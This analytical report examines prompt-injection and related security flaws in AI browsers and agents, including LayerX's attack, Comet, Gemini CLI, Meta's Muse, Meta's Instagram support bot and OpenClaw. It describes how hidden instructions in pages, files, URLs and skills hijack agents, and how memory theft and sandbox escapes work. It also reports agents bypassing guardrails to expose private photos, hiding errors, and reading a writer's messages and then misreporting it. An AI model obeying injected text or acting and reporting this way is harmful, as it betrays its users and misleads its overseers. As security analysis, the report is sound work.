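The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* says at the top that most of the browsers still fall for the trick. The evidence doesn't establish this, because LayerX reported the flaw to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026 and its account describes no later retest of Comet or the three smaller browsers. A company that ignores a report can still block the attack unintentionally months later by switching to a newer model. The body of the article says only that most of the browsers "may" still be vulnerable.

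If one vendor had simply made a programming mistake, its rivals should mostly have resisted the same attack, as happened with Gemini CLI. Tracebit hid instructions in a text file that came with some code. Gemini CLI normally asked before running a command, but it checked commands against those the user had already approved so crudely that a harmful command could pass for a harmless one. The display could also hide what had run. The rival coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear vulnerable when Tracebit examined them. Both checked commands properly, and their models seemed better at resisting the injected text. Google had made a programming mistake that it could correct.

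LayerX's result points to a weakness in the whole class of product, because each agent let a stranger's web page redefine its task while it had access to the user's private accounts. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes a second attack, in which the security company Cato Networks hid instructions in a web address and made AI browsers display wrong medicine doses while the user was on a trusted pharmaceutical site. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Comet were all susceptible, so users can't expect to avoid this kind of flaw by changing browsers.

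The failure of all six browsers is less conclusive than it sounds. The smaller browsers may run on models from the same few laboratories, so the test may have included fewer than six independent trials. LayerX doesn't report attack success rates, so its list doesn't distinguish an agent that fell for the puzzle once in twenty tries from one that fell for it every time. It also doesn't report how many puzzles it tried before finding one that worked on all six.

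The failure also came partly from the vendors' shared choice to let their agents copy from logged-in accounts without asking the user first. LayerX points out that asking would have interrupted the attack. Prompt injection has no complete solution, but the vendors could still have made this theft harder. They had some reason not to, since an agent that asks permission at every step is tiresome to use.

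### How the developers replied

OpenAI's position was the easiest to defend because it had never promised that Atlas would resist every attack. In its launch announcement, it warned that "our safeguards will not stop every attack that emerges" and advised users to limit the agent's access. It also described agent mode as an early experience, available in preview to paying subscribers. When Fortune asked about the first demonstrations, OpenAI referred to an earlier post in which its security chief called the problem unsolved. The demonstrations confirmed the warning, but they did not settle whether a warning was enough.

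Google disputed how much its users were exposed. It told Tracebit that its security model for Gemini CLI relied on sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do, and that users who ran it without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. Tracebit confirmed the warning, but Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, which made Google's argument much weaker.

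Perplexity's response was the most combative. On 27 August 2025, LayerX reported an earlier attack in which a user clicked a link containing instructions for Comet's assistant. LayerX says its demonstrations took emails and calendar entries that the user had allowed the assistant to access. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". If the demonstrations worked as LayerX describes, this reply is hard to defend, because a single click by the user would let an attacker steal their email.

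Perplexity had a better case for disputing the findings of SquareX, another browser-security company. SquareX found that Comet had a built-in extension that users couldn't turn off and that could run commands on their computers, which browsers normally forbid. To abuse it, an attacker would have to take over the extension or gain access to Perplexity's own site. SquareX demonstrated the danger with a fake extension that ran ransomware. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity dismissed this as "fake security research" because a person had to install the malicious extension by hand. SquareX replied that other attack methods would need less help from the user.

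The two companies disagreed even about whether SquareX had reported the flaw properly. SquareX said it submitted its findings on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity told the technology site TechRadar, in *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, that it received a link to a document it couldn't open, asked for access and never got a reply. Perplexity still changed Comet to block the attack, which it called a precaution and SquareX treated as a vindication.

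Both sides had a point. Someone who has been persuaded to install malware by hand is at risk with any browser, so the demonstration was poor evidence that a stranger could easily attack a Comet user. It was better evidence that a break-in at Perplexity, which would be unlikely but very harmful, could have given an attacker control of many users' computers. Because the demonstration involved no prompt injection, a tally of Comet's prompt injection flaws should leave it out, even though a headline about Comet's "vulnerabilities" would probably count it.

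### What the number of days measures

Even the launch date can be uncertain. Perplexity gave Comet to some Windows users as a beta in June 2025 and started selling it on 9 July as part of a $200-a-month subscription. PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout* dates the free public release to 2 October. Brave's exploit came 42 days after the July release and 43 days before the October one. The October date better fits the idea of testing on the general public, and by that measure Perplexity had a public warning well before launch.

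The publication date depends on negotiations between researchers and developers. Brave reported a flaw in Fellou on 20 August 2025 and the screenshot flaw in Comet on 1 October, then published both on 21 October, 62 and 20 days later. It held back a third flaw, in the browser Opera Neon, a little longer at the vendor's request. Zenity reported its Comet flaws in 2025 and published its findings only after Perplexity fixed the flaws in February 2026.

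These delays protect users, but they can make a slow developer look better. Google first rated the Gemini CLI report low severity and took 26 days to upgrade it. It fixed the flaw two days later. If Google had recognised the danger at once and fixed the flaw just as quickly, Tracebit might have published within about a week of launch. Google's users would have been safer, but its time to first public exploit would have looked much worse.

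Popularity matters too. Suppose that m researchers examine a product and that each of them, independently, has the same small chance r of finding a flaw on any given day. The average wait until the first discovery is then roughly

1 / (m × r) days

If each researcher has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw on any given day, ten researchers will need about 100 days on average to find one, while 200 will need about five, even though the product is equally secure in both cases. OpenAI launched Atlas worldwide to anyone with a Mac, and many security researchers must have tried it that afternoon. An exploit on the first day shows that at least one flaw was easy to find, but not that Atlas was weaker than a browser that attracted less attention.

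The published record also leaves out products that nobody has broken. Suppose companies launch forty agents in a year and researchers publish attacks on ten of them, six within a week of launch. Then 60% of the agents with published attacks were broken within a week, but only 15% of all forty were. Statisticians deal with this by keeping the unbroken products in the data and recording each as having lasted at least as long as it has been on the market. Even then, an agent may be unbroken only because nobody seriously attacked it, which is hard to rule out because researchers seldom report failed attempts.

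Press coverage makes this worse, because a quick and vivid attack is a good story. The Brave researcher's account in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* lists coverage of the team's work by NBC News, CNET, Ars Technica and several others. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams whose successful attacks on AI agents appeared within about ten days in July 2026, one of which used a flaw in Claude for Chrome. The teams may have made their findings at quite different times.

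Many of the finders also have products to sell, and they gain when AI browsers look dangerous and those products look necessary. LayerX markets protection for Atlas, Comet and Genspark, three of the six products on its list of failures, and Tracebit's account of the Gemini flaw opens with an advertisement for its own detection service. Brave is a direct competitor. As Willison noted, it was developing an agent for its own browser and found the Comet flaw while comparing that agent with other companies' products.

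Rivals and vendors report many of these flaws, which is a good reason to be cautious about their choice of examples and their estimates of severity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Google and Perplexity patched flaws that these companies reported, and journalists reproduced the first attack on Atlas. Without rivals and vendors, there would be far fewer findings, since somebody has to pay for the work. Perplexity paid for the Trail of Bits audit, and the public waited about ten months to read it.

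A short time to first public exploit is more informative than a long one. When an outsider breaks a product within days, the developer's own testing either missed an easy attack or found it and accepted the risk. A product with no public exploit after months may be secure, but it may also have attracted little attention, or a privately reported flaw may still be under review. Comparing two products by days to first exploit is rarely useful unless similar people spent similar effort on both.

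The number also doesn't measure how much harm a flaw did. The document that produced three silly words and the Reddit comment that led to an account takeover each count as one exploit. Both were demonstrations. Perplexity said during the SquareX dispute that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users, which is mildly reassuring, but a company can only know about attacks that leave a trace. Tracebit looked for a way for Gemini CLI users to check whether someone had used the flaw against them, and found that the tool's logs seemed to record what users typed but not the commands the agent ran.

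## Meta's Muse agent from delayed launch to disclosed flaws

Meta spent months securing its agent Muse before releasing it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and published an unusually detailed account of the protections. Outside researchers still found serious flaws within weeks. Few developers have prepared as much, so the case gives some idea of how much preparation can achieve.

Muse can send email, book travel and buy things, and it keeps working while the user is away. The basic version is free, and heavy users pay $20 or $100 a month. Katie Paul of Reuters reports that Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, the program behind the agents that twenty researchers easily broke in *Agents of Chaos*.

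### How the protections work

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) concedes that any agent like Muse will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta therefore assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this approach, and Meta has tried it with millions of Muse users.

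If an attacker emails a Muse user a message with hidden instructions telling the agent to send the user's tax documents to a stranger, the attack must get through several layers of defense.

1. Meta trained the model to recognise prompt injection, and separate models and classifiers inspect what goes into it and what comes out. They should stop familiar injections. New ones may get through, as they do with any trained defence.
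2. If the injection works, the attacker controls the agent, but the agent runs inside an isolated cell with its own files and restricted access to the operating system. Even full administrator rights inside the cell give it no such rights outside. The cell should prevent a hijacked agent from switching off its monitors or reading files that Meta keeps elsewhere on the machine.
3. The passwords and access tokens for the user's accounts are outside the cell. The agent works with stand-ins, which Mathrubhumi (2026) calls surrogate tokens, and the real ones replace them only as a request leaves the machine. A hijacked agent therefore can't send anyone the user's password. It can still use the account, so this layer does nothing for the tax documents.
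4. A separate process called Sentinel checks whatever the agent tries to send out. It looks for a policy that authorises the action, according to SiliconANGLE. This should stop the documents from going to an unknown address, though it may not help if the attacker finds a route that the policies already allow.
5. Sentinel can also refer an action to the user for approval, and Muse is supposed to ask before the more sensitive ones. An attentive user could refuse to send the documents.
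6. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. If everything else fails, the attacker should get one user's data and nobody else's, and should not reach Meta's internal systems.

Users can also set limits. They choose which apps to connect and whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it (Meta, 2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* adds that a permission can cover a single task, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them. This compromise is sensible, but it means a hijacked agent will be able to take some actions without asking the user.

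Several layers protect a user best when they fail independently. Suppose that an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Muse's cell, its store of credentials and Sentinel are all in the same virtual machine. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that Sentinel "runs on that same machine, kept apart from Muse at the system level". Linux, the operating system, enforces this separation, so a serious enough flaw in Linux could defeat all three protections at once. The chance of defeating all three would then be the chance of finding that one flaw, which might be one in ten.

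### Preparation and the last days before launch

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had planned to release Muse in April but delayed it for security work. He told Paul that the extra work had let Muse "hit the minimum bar we needed to", but that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake. Outsiders cannot easily assess that bar unless Meta says what it measures, such as an attack success rate.

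Sheasha says Meta prepared in three ways. Its staff had used Muse since early 2026. The company also ran a private bounty and did what Sheasha calls agentic red teaming, which presumably means that AI agents carried out the attacks.

Meta had already conceded in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that an earlier model was susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it worked as an agent.

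The most alarming problem found before launch, however, was with the virtual machines, the outermost layer. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, obtained an internal post in which three Meta executives described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the Linux software that runs the virtual machines, and an escape lets someone inside one virtual machine reach the computer underneath or other users' virtual machines. According to Koebler's source at Meta and internal documents, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive company databases. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

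That work began on 27 August, twelve days before the launch. The executives wrote that it took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch. Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. These are the views of one anonymous person, and Koebler points out that a late security push is not unusual for a big product. But the executives' internal post confirms that the flaws were real and that the work started late.

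The delay from April may have helped in a way Meta couldn't have planned. At least one of the escapes was related to a KVM flaw that became known in July. If Muse had launched in April, it would probably have run for about three months on software with a flaw Meta didn't know about.

Staff were still reporting failures in launch week. In internal posts that Paul saw, one employee described Muse as so useful that it had become "the third participant" on a honeymoon, but another reported that an agent asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. A third had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about fifteen minutes and ignored other errors without telling the user. Meta's chief technology officer also complained of being logged out repeatedly.

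Of these failures, only the one with the photos is a security issue, and it involved no attacker. An agent that bypasses a guardrail to finish an innocent task is still a security concern, because a hijacked agent might bypass it too. Meta didn't respond to Paul's questions about the posts.

On launch day Meta opened its bounty to everyone. It offers up to $300,000, and Koebler found that the top reward is for escaping from a virtual machine into Meta's own systems. A prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000. For comparison, the whole prize fund of Gray Swan's 2025 contest was $171,800. Meta's rewards give skilled researchers a good reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, although few reports are likely to earn the maximum.

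### The flaws that became public

Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the first flaw, which was in the Muse Mac app that Meta had released on 17 September. Columbus (2026) reported the disclosure on 22 September, a day after Wardle made it, in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. An undocumented setting let any program on the Mac redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the user's agent. In a demonstration, Wardle used the hijacked session to find the location of an iPhone linked to the account.

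Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta stressed that an attacker could not use the flaw remotely, because it required malicious software already running on the Mac. He was right, but Wardle replied that attackers often trick people into running such software by getting them to paste a command. The demonstration also showed how an agent makes an ordinary infection worse, since malware on one computer could reach the user's phone.

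The flaw was in an app released nine days after the launch, and it did not defeat any of the protections in Meta's cloud. Sheasha's account of the design lists only the phone apps and the website. A developer who adds a new way into a product has to test again, even if the earlier testing was thorough.

The second flaw came through the bounty. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) relays a 25 September report based on an internal Meta document. An outside researcher had found a way for an attacker to get into a user's virtual machine, which holds the user's emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, and was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. Reuters mentions no date for a fix. A warning may persuade some people to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't protect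 those who have already connected them and don't read it.

In October the problem was a feature for sharing conversations. When a user shared a chat, Muse created a web address containing the chat's title and some random characters. Such links are normally reasonably private because strangers can't guess them. But Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) explains that Meta put the title in the subdomain, the part of an address that comes before the site's name. Computers look up that part in DNS, the internet's public directory, and some companies keep searchable records of these lookups. The security firm Claroc reported finding more than 6,800 addresses with a single query of one such collection.

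The chats included loan applications, bank transactions and company revenue documents, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026). Accounts differ on how much the researchers opened. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that they accessed 6,800 conversations, whereas *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they found 6,800 addresses, which is the safer reading. Meta had suspended sharing by 20 October. Forty pages tested afterwards no longer opened, but their addresses were still on record, so any revealing titles in them may still be readable.

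The most serious attack on the agent itself became public on 20 November, when the security firm NebuSec described a chain of flaws. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), the first stage only required the agent to open a malicious web page. The page could make Muse send the user's past conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and could also alter them. No approval request appeared, and the data left the machine even though Sentinel was supposed to be the only way out.

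Altering the memories may be worse than stealing them, because Muse uses them in later tasks. An attacker who can rewrite them might influence the agent long after the user has closed the page.

In the second stage, the researchers combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and took full control of the user's virtual machine. This defeated all the protections running on that machine and gave them access to the stored credentials, the user's files and Sentinel itself. They did not reach the shared server or other users' machines, so the outermost layer of protection held, at least in this demonstration.

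NebuSec believes the attack succeeded even though each control worked as designed. This is plausible for the first stage, and would mean that the design left a route open. It is a generous description of the second stage, because the cell was there to keep the agent away from the credentials and a kernel flaw let the researchers through. NebuSec says Meta's team fixed everything before publication, but Meta has not confirmed this.

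### Which reports overlap

Muse has fewer reported flaws than the dozen that headlines might suggest, because the October stories by Engadget, Futurism and several others all concern a single discovery by Claroc. The remaining coverage describes the flaws listed below, with days counted from the launch on 8 September.

| Flaw | Days to publication | Began with prompt injection? | What failed | Repair |
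|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac app | 13 | No | The app, outside the cloud design | Within a day |
| Bounty report | 17 | Unknown | Access to a user's virtual machine | Clearer warning; no fix date given |
| Escapes from virtual machines | 27 | Not as reported | The wall between users and Meta's systems | Urgent work from 27 August |
| Shared chats | 42 | No | The sharing feature | Feature suspended |
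| NebuSec's chain | 73 | Yes, through a web page | Sentinel, then everything inside one machine | Before publication, according to NebuSec |

The Mac flaw and the one in the bounty report are different, though they became public within a week of each other. Wardle's Mac flaw was already public when The Information described the other as previously undisclosed. The escapes are separate from both, because Meta's own engineers found them before launch and they led out of a virtual machine rather than into one.

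The bounty report could overlap with NebuSec's chain, since both involved access to a single user's machine and NebuSec also reported its findings to Meta privately. The Hacker News contrasts NebuSec's work with Wardle's but does not mention the bounty report. The total is therefore four or five if the escapes count as one.

Most of Muse's known problems were ordinary mistakes in the software around the model. Only NebuSec's attack definitely involved prompt injection. The sharing flaw would have been just as bad in a product without AI, and the Mac flaw was a forgotten setting. But such mistakes do more damage in an agent, because it gathers a person's email, files and accounts in one place.

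### How many people were exposed

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.5 million times in its first 13 days and 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. These figures don't measure how many people used Muse, because some will have downloaded the app without connecting anything to it, and the figures exclude people who used Muse through WhatsApp or the web.

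Each flaw exposed a different group. Wardle's flaw affected people who had installed the Mac app, which had been out for four days. NebuSec's first stage could in principle have worked on anyone whose agent opened a malicious page. Even if each of the 6,800 shared chats came from a different person, that is about one person for every 400 downloads in the first two weeks, and downloads had certainly grown by October.

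None of these reports describes exploitation in the wild. NebuSec and Wardle demonstrated their attacks on test systems. This doesn't establish that nobody was harmed. The Hacker News notes that NebuSec's account leaves open whether anyone accessed users' data before the fixes, and Meta has not commented.

The shared chats come closest to confirmed harm. Anyone who ran the right search could read real people's financial details, and outsiders did read some of them. It is unknown whether a criminal ran the same search before Claroc did. Some of the documents belonged to companies, which may not have known that an employee was using Muse. Columbus found that Muse gives individual users a record of what their agent has done but found no equivalent for employers.

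A user can also lose privacy without any flaw of this kind. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that the agent browsed a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. This is one person's experience, but it resembles the iCloud photos incident that a Meta employee reported in launch week.

### What the preparation achieved

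Meta tested Muse by releasing it, despite all the work done before launch. The company knew that prompt injection was unsolved, let anyone in the United States sign up, and invited the public to look for flaws from the first day.

The preparation did make the release safer. In Comet, a hidden comment on a web page was enough to expose a login code and let an attacker take over the user's account. NebuSec needed a malicious page, a browser flaw and a kernel flaw to reach the credentials in Muse, and even then it controlled only one person's machine. Conversations and memories had much weaker protection, since the malicious page alone was enough to steal them. Meta protected passwords most strongly, but for many people, having a year of private conversations with an assistant stolen would be at least as painful.

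Muse also went 73 days before a detailed prompt injection attack appeared, which compares well with 42 days for Comet and zero for Atlas. The delay is somewhat better evidence of security than it would be for an obscure product, since Muse topped the American charts for free apps and Meta was offering up to $130,000 for this kind of attack. It is still weak evidence, because NebuSec waited for the fixes before publishing, and the flaw in the September bounty report may also have been a prompt injection.

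More time before launch would have helped with only some of the flaws. NebuSec's chain took skill to find, and another month of red teaming might well have missed it. The other two flaws that outsiders published in detail were easier to find. Wardle disclosed the Mac flaw four days after the app came out, and Claroc found the other with one search. An ordinary security review of each new feature, which companies did long before there were agents, would have had a good chance of catching both. Meta seems to have prepared better for the new and difficult problem than for the familiar ones.

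The escapes raise a different doubt, because Meta's engineers found those flaws in time. The company could have delayed the launch until the flaws were repaired and somebody had attacked the repairs. If Koebler's source is right, it instead asked for fixes that would not delay the launch. Meta had already postponed Muse once and may have been reluctant to do so again. A Meta spokesperson told Koebler that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". But testing is much less useful if the launch date stays fixed whatever the testers find.

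Meta also plans a "Confidential VM" that encrypts the user's whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. It should keep Meta's own staff out, and it might limit what an attacker could read after escaping to the shared server. It would probably not have stopped NebuSec's attack, which started inside the machine, where the agent must be able to read the user's data to work.

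## When attackers find the flaw first

No criminal is known to have exploited Muse's flaws, but attackers used another Meta agent against thousands of people. In the spring of 2026, they took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords. Meta discovered this only on the day that instructions for doing it spread across the messaging service Telegram.

### An assistant that could reset passwords

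Meta previewed the assistant in December 2025 and began a worldwide rollout in March 2026. According to Meta (2026), it could report scams, change privacy settings, edit profiles and reset passwords, and it usually responded within five seconds. Most of these features came to Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, beginning with "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

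People needed this kind of help. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that Meta credits its automated support with a 30% increase in 2025 in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

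Account recovery is also dangerous to automate, because the person asking claims to have lost the usual proof of ownership, and a thief would claim the same. A service can reduce this risk by sending a reset link to the email address on file, since a thief usually can't read email sent there. But when an attacker asked Meta's assistant to link a new address to somebody else's account, it sent a code to the new address. Once the attacker repeated the code, the assistant offered a button for choosing a new password. The code didn't prove who owned the account, because the attacker had supplied the address it was sent to.

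Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot into granting*, confirmed that a mailbox shown in an attacker's video had received such a code. Instagram also checked where a request seemed to come from, but attackers could fake their location.

Some of the attackers wanted attention and posted pro-Iranian messages from the Obama White House's dormant account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Others wanted money and took short or memorable usernames, which can sell for thousands of dollars each. Krebs on Security reports the attackers' claim that the usernames they took were worth more than half a million dollars.

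None of the victims had to use the assistant or know it existed. People who ran Comet or Muse had chosen to install an agent, whereas Meta's assistant put Instagram users at risk as soon as a stranger could talk to it about their accounts.

### Forty-four days

The best figures come from a notice that Meta filed with the state of Maine. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April 2026 as the date of the breach, 31 May as the date of its discovery and 20,225 as the number of people affected. From 17 April to 31 May is 44 days, so the average is

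20,225 / 44 ≈ 460 accounts a day

The real rate probably varied a lot. Meta has published no daily figures, but instructions appeared in several Telegram channels on 31 May, and attacks presumably surged once anyone could follow them. If half the takeovers happened in the last three days, the earlier rate was about 250 a day.

The start date is uncertain too. Neowin's *People found a way to trick Meta's AI into handing over Instagram* traces the attacks back to February. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw was several months old. Meta's date of 17 April is more credible than talk on Telegram because Meta can search its own records, but it may only be the date of the earliest misuse Meta could identify.

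The total of 20,225 may be somewhat too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted that state's 37 victims. It included people if the tool had reset their password, they had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and an outsider had probably entered their account. Some of them may have been rightful owners who had used the tool to get back in.

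Internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan put the number of affected accounts higher, at about 34,000. Attackers got into about 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have protected many of the other 14,000, since, according to the letter, attackers could not get past it with a new password alone.

Both totals count accounts, but the harm could extend beyond those accounts. A stolen account contains private messages that other people wrote. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users in June, warned that attackers might also have entered linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers looked at.

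### A gullible model or a missing check

Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) describes the assistant as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. According to the article, attackers talked the model into handing over accounts, much as con artists have long done with human support staff. Speaking to Krebs on Security, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, made the same comparison.

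Meta blames ordinary software for the failure. In its letter to Nebraska, the company says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" allowed the error. The system should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account and rejected the request if it didn't, but it sent the reset link instead. A Meta spokesperson told Isaac and Tan that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

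The filing gives good reason to think the missing check was decisive. A working check would have stopped the software from sending a link for the wrong address, even if attackers had fully persuaded the model to request one. A plain web form without the check would have been just as easy to abuse. The attackers also did very little persuading and mostly just stated what they wanted. Willison thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and it doesn't, because the attackers typed their requests straight into the chat.

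Meta's internal decisions fit its explanation. According to the documents Isaac and Tan saw, the company paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, but otherwise agreed to "leave all products on". Leaving them on would have been reckless if its engineers believed the model would give any account to anyone who asked. But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its agents running, because it had just introduced one that other businesses could use for customer service.

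"Functioned as intended" is still an odd description of an assistant that let strangers into the Obama White House's account. It makes sense only if Meta intended the model to pass on whatever address it received and leave the checking to other software. That is a sensible division of labour if the other software works. A human employee might have hesitated to move a former president's account to an unknown mailbox, even without a rule against it. If Meta had been relying on that hesitation, automation removed an unwritten safeguard.

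The letter is also a company's account of its own failure, signed by one of its lawyers, and no outsider has published an examination of the code. The letter doesn't state whether anyone had tested the assistant with an address that didn't belong to the account, which requires no expertise in AI. Strangers could talk to the assistant and, through it, use every function it could call, so those functions needed the same testing as a public web page.

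Some reports don't fit Meta's explanation. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* relays claims that takeovers continued after Meta had declared the problem solved, including the takeover of an account with two-factor authentication. Malwarebytes mentions another attack that supposedly used hidden characters to manipulate the model. Nobody has confirmed either report, but if either is right, the missing check doesn't fully explain the attacks.

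### Why no warning came in time

Researchers privately reported a flaw in Gemini CLI within 2 days of its launch and one in Comet within 16 days. As far as the record shows, nobody reported the Instagram flaw to Meta before 31 May. In its letter, Meta says only that it discovered the flaw, and it credits no outside researcher.

Limited access may partly explain why attackers found the flaw first. Meta was offering login help only in selected cases, and researchers who never saw the chat couldn't test it. Attackers faced the same limit but had more reason to get around it, because they could steal valuable usernames and sell them, while someone who reported the flaw could only hope for a reward. The attack also took so little skill that the first person to find it may not have been a researcher, and so may have had no professional reputation to gain by reporting it.

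Some researchers may have known about the method shortly before Meta did. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* describes Telegram groups, some of them for security researchers, that had been sharing videos of it for several days. By then, reporting it privately to Meta could not have kept it from criminals.

The victims had the earliest evidence. Neowin found complaints online from people who had received password reset messages they hadn't requested. But users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human at Meta. Replacing support staff with an agent can therefore both give attackers a way in and leave victims unable to report the attack.

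Meta's monitoring didn't stop the attacks either. Its March announcement had described an AI system that prevented a takeover by detecting three changes together: a login from a new place, a new password and edits to the profile. The Instagram attackers could avoid the first signal by faking their location. Meta also planned to take several years to introduce such systems across its apps, so this one may not have been monitoring the stolen accounts.

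If a researcher had told Meta on the sixteenth day of the attacks and Meta had turned the tool off two days later, attackers would have taken about 8,300 accounts at the average rate, instead of 20,225. The report would have prevented even more takeovers if most of them came near the end.

### OpenClaw and the missing operator

Meta turned the tool off the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and locked the affected accounts until their owners proved who they were. Nobody can shut down OpenClaw for everyone in this way. OpenClaw, the agent program used in the experiments in *Agents of Chaos*, is free to download and runs on people's own machines, so no company decides who may use it. Its developers can publish a fix, but they can't make anyone install it.

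*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025. By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

By then, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed more than 100 in OpenClaw, 5 of them critical and 41 high-severity. The list doesn't show how often attackers used these flaws, and its length partly reflects how many people were looking for them. But attackers can learn from every published flaw what to try against users who haven't updated.

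The program's add-ons are better evidence of real attackers. OpenClaw users can extend their agents with "skills", which are written instructions for new tasks, sometimes with programs attached. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. Pirch and colleagues put the number of available skills at over a million a few months later, so the malicious ones may have been well under 0.1% of the total. That low share isn't reassuring without download figures, because one popular malicious skill could do more harm than hundreds that nobody installs.

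A malicious skill can attack in two ways. An attached program can infect the computer like any other malicious download, without involving the model. The skill's written instructions can also direct the agent to act against its user. This closely resembles prompt injection, except that the user installed the text on purpose. The agent can also install skills itself, so the user may not have chosen them.

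Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar programs and found that several of their protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four programs enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so no strong barrier separated the two. OpenClaw's written safety rules are text that the model reads along with everything else, so later text can override them. Established methods from operating systems could fix many of these problems, but for now, safe use requires detailed knowledge and careful configuration, and most people who download a popular free program don't have the knowledge or patience for that.

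Nobody can produce a figure like Meta's 20,225 for OpenClaw, because no operator has records of who runs it, which skills they installed or what their agents did. An internet scan can find installations that attackers could reach, but it can't show which ones they have robbed. The firm figures therefore cover flaws and malicious add-ons, while the number of victims and the money they lost remain unconfirmed.

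### How criminals use prompt injection

The Instagram takeovers are the clearest case of an AI agent causing large-scale harm, but they didn't involve prompt injection. The evidence that criminals use prompt injection is weaker, and much of it concerns attempts, tools or demonstrations.

| Evidence | What kind it is | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers, April to May 2026 | Observed attacks with victims, without prompt injection | What the attackers read |
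| Malicious OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | Observed attempts, some possibly close to prompt injection | How many users they harmed |
| Web pages with instructions for agents, September 2025 to September 2026 | Observed attempts | Who wrote them and how many worked |
| Phishing emails written for AI assistants, October 2026 | Observed attempts | Whether any worked |
| Criminal tools for prompt injection, August 2026 | Tools in development | Whether they work and who uses them |
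| Researchers' attacks on Comet, Atlas and Muse | Demonstrations | Whether criminals used the same flaws |

In November 2025, OpenAI reported no significant use of prompt injection. Phishing emails found by Barracuda show that some criminals have tried it since then. Chen and colleagues counted roughly 58,000 web pages containing injections, which suggests that attempts are common. When the researchers replayed some of these injections word for word, they worked 0.5% to 4% of the time. If the injections on all the pages worked that often, an agent that opened each page once would follow the injected instructions about 290 to 2,300 times.

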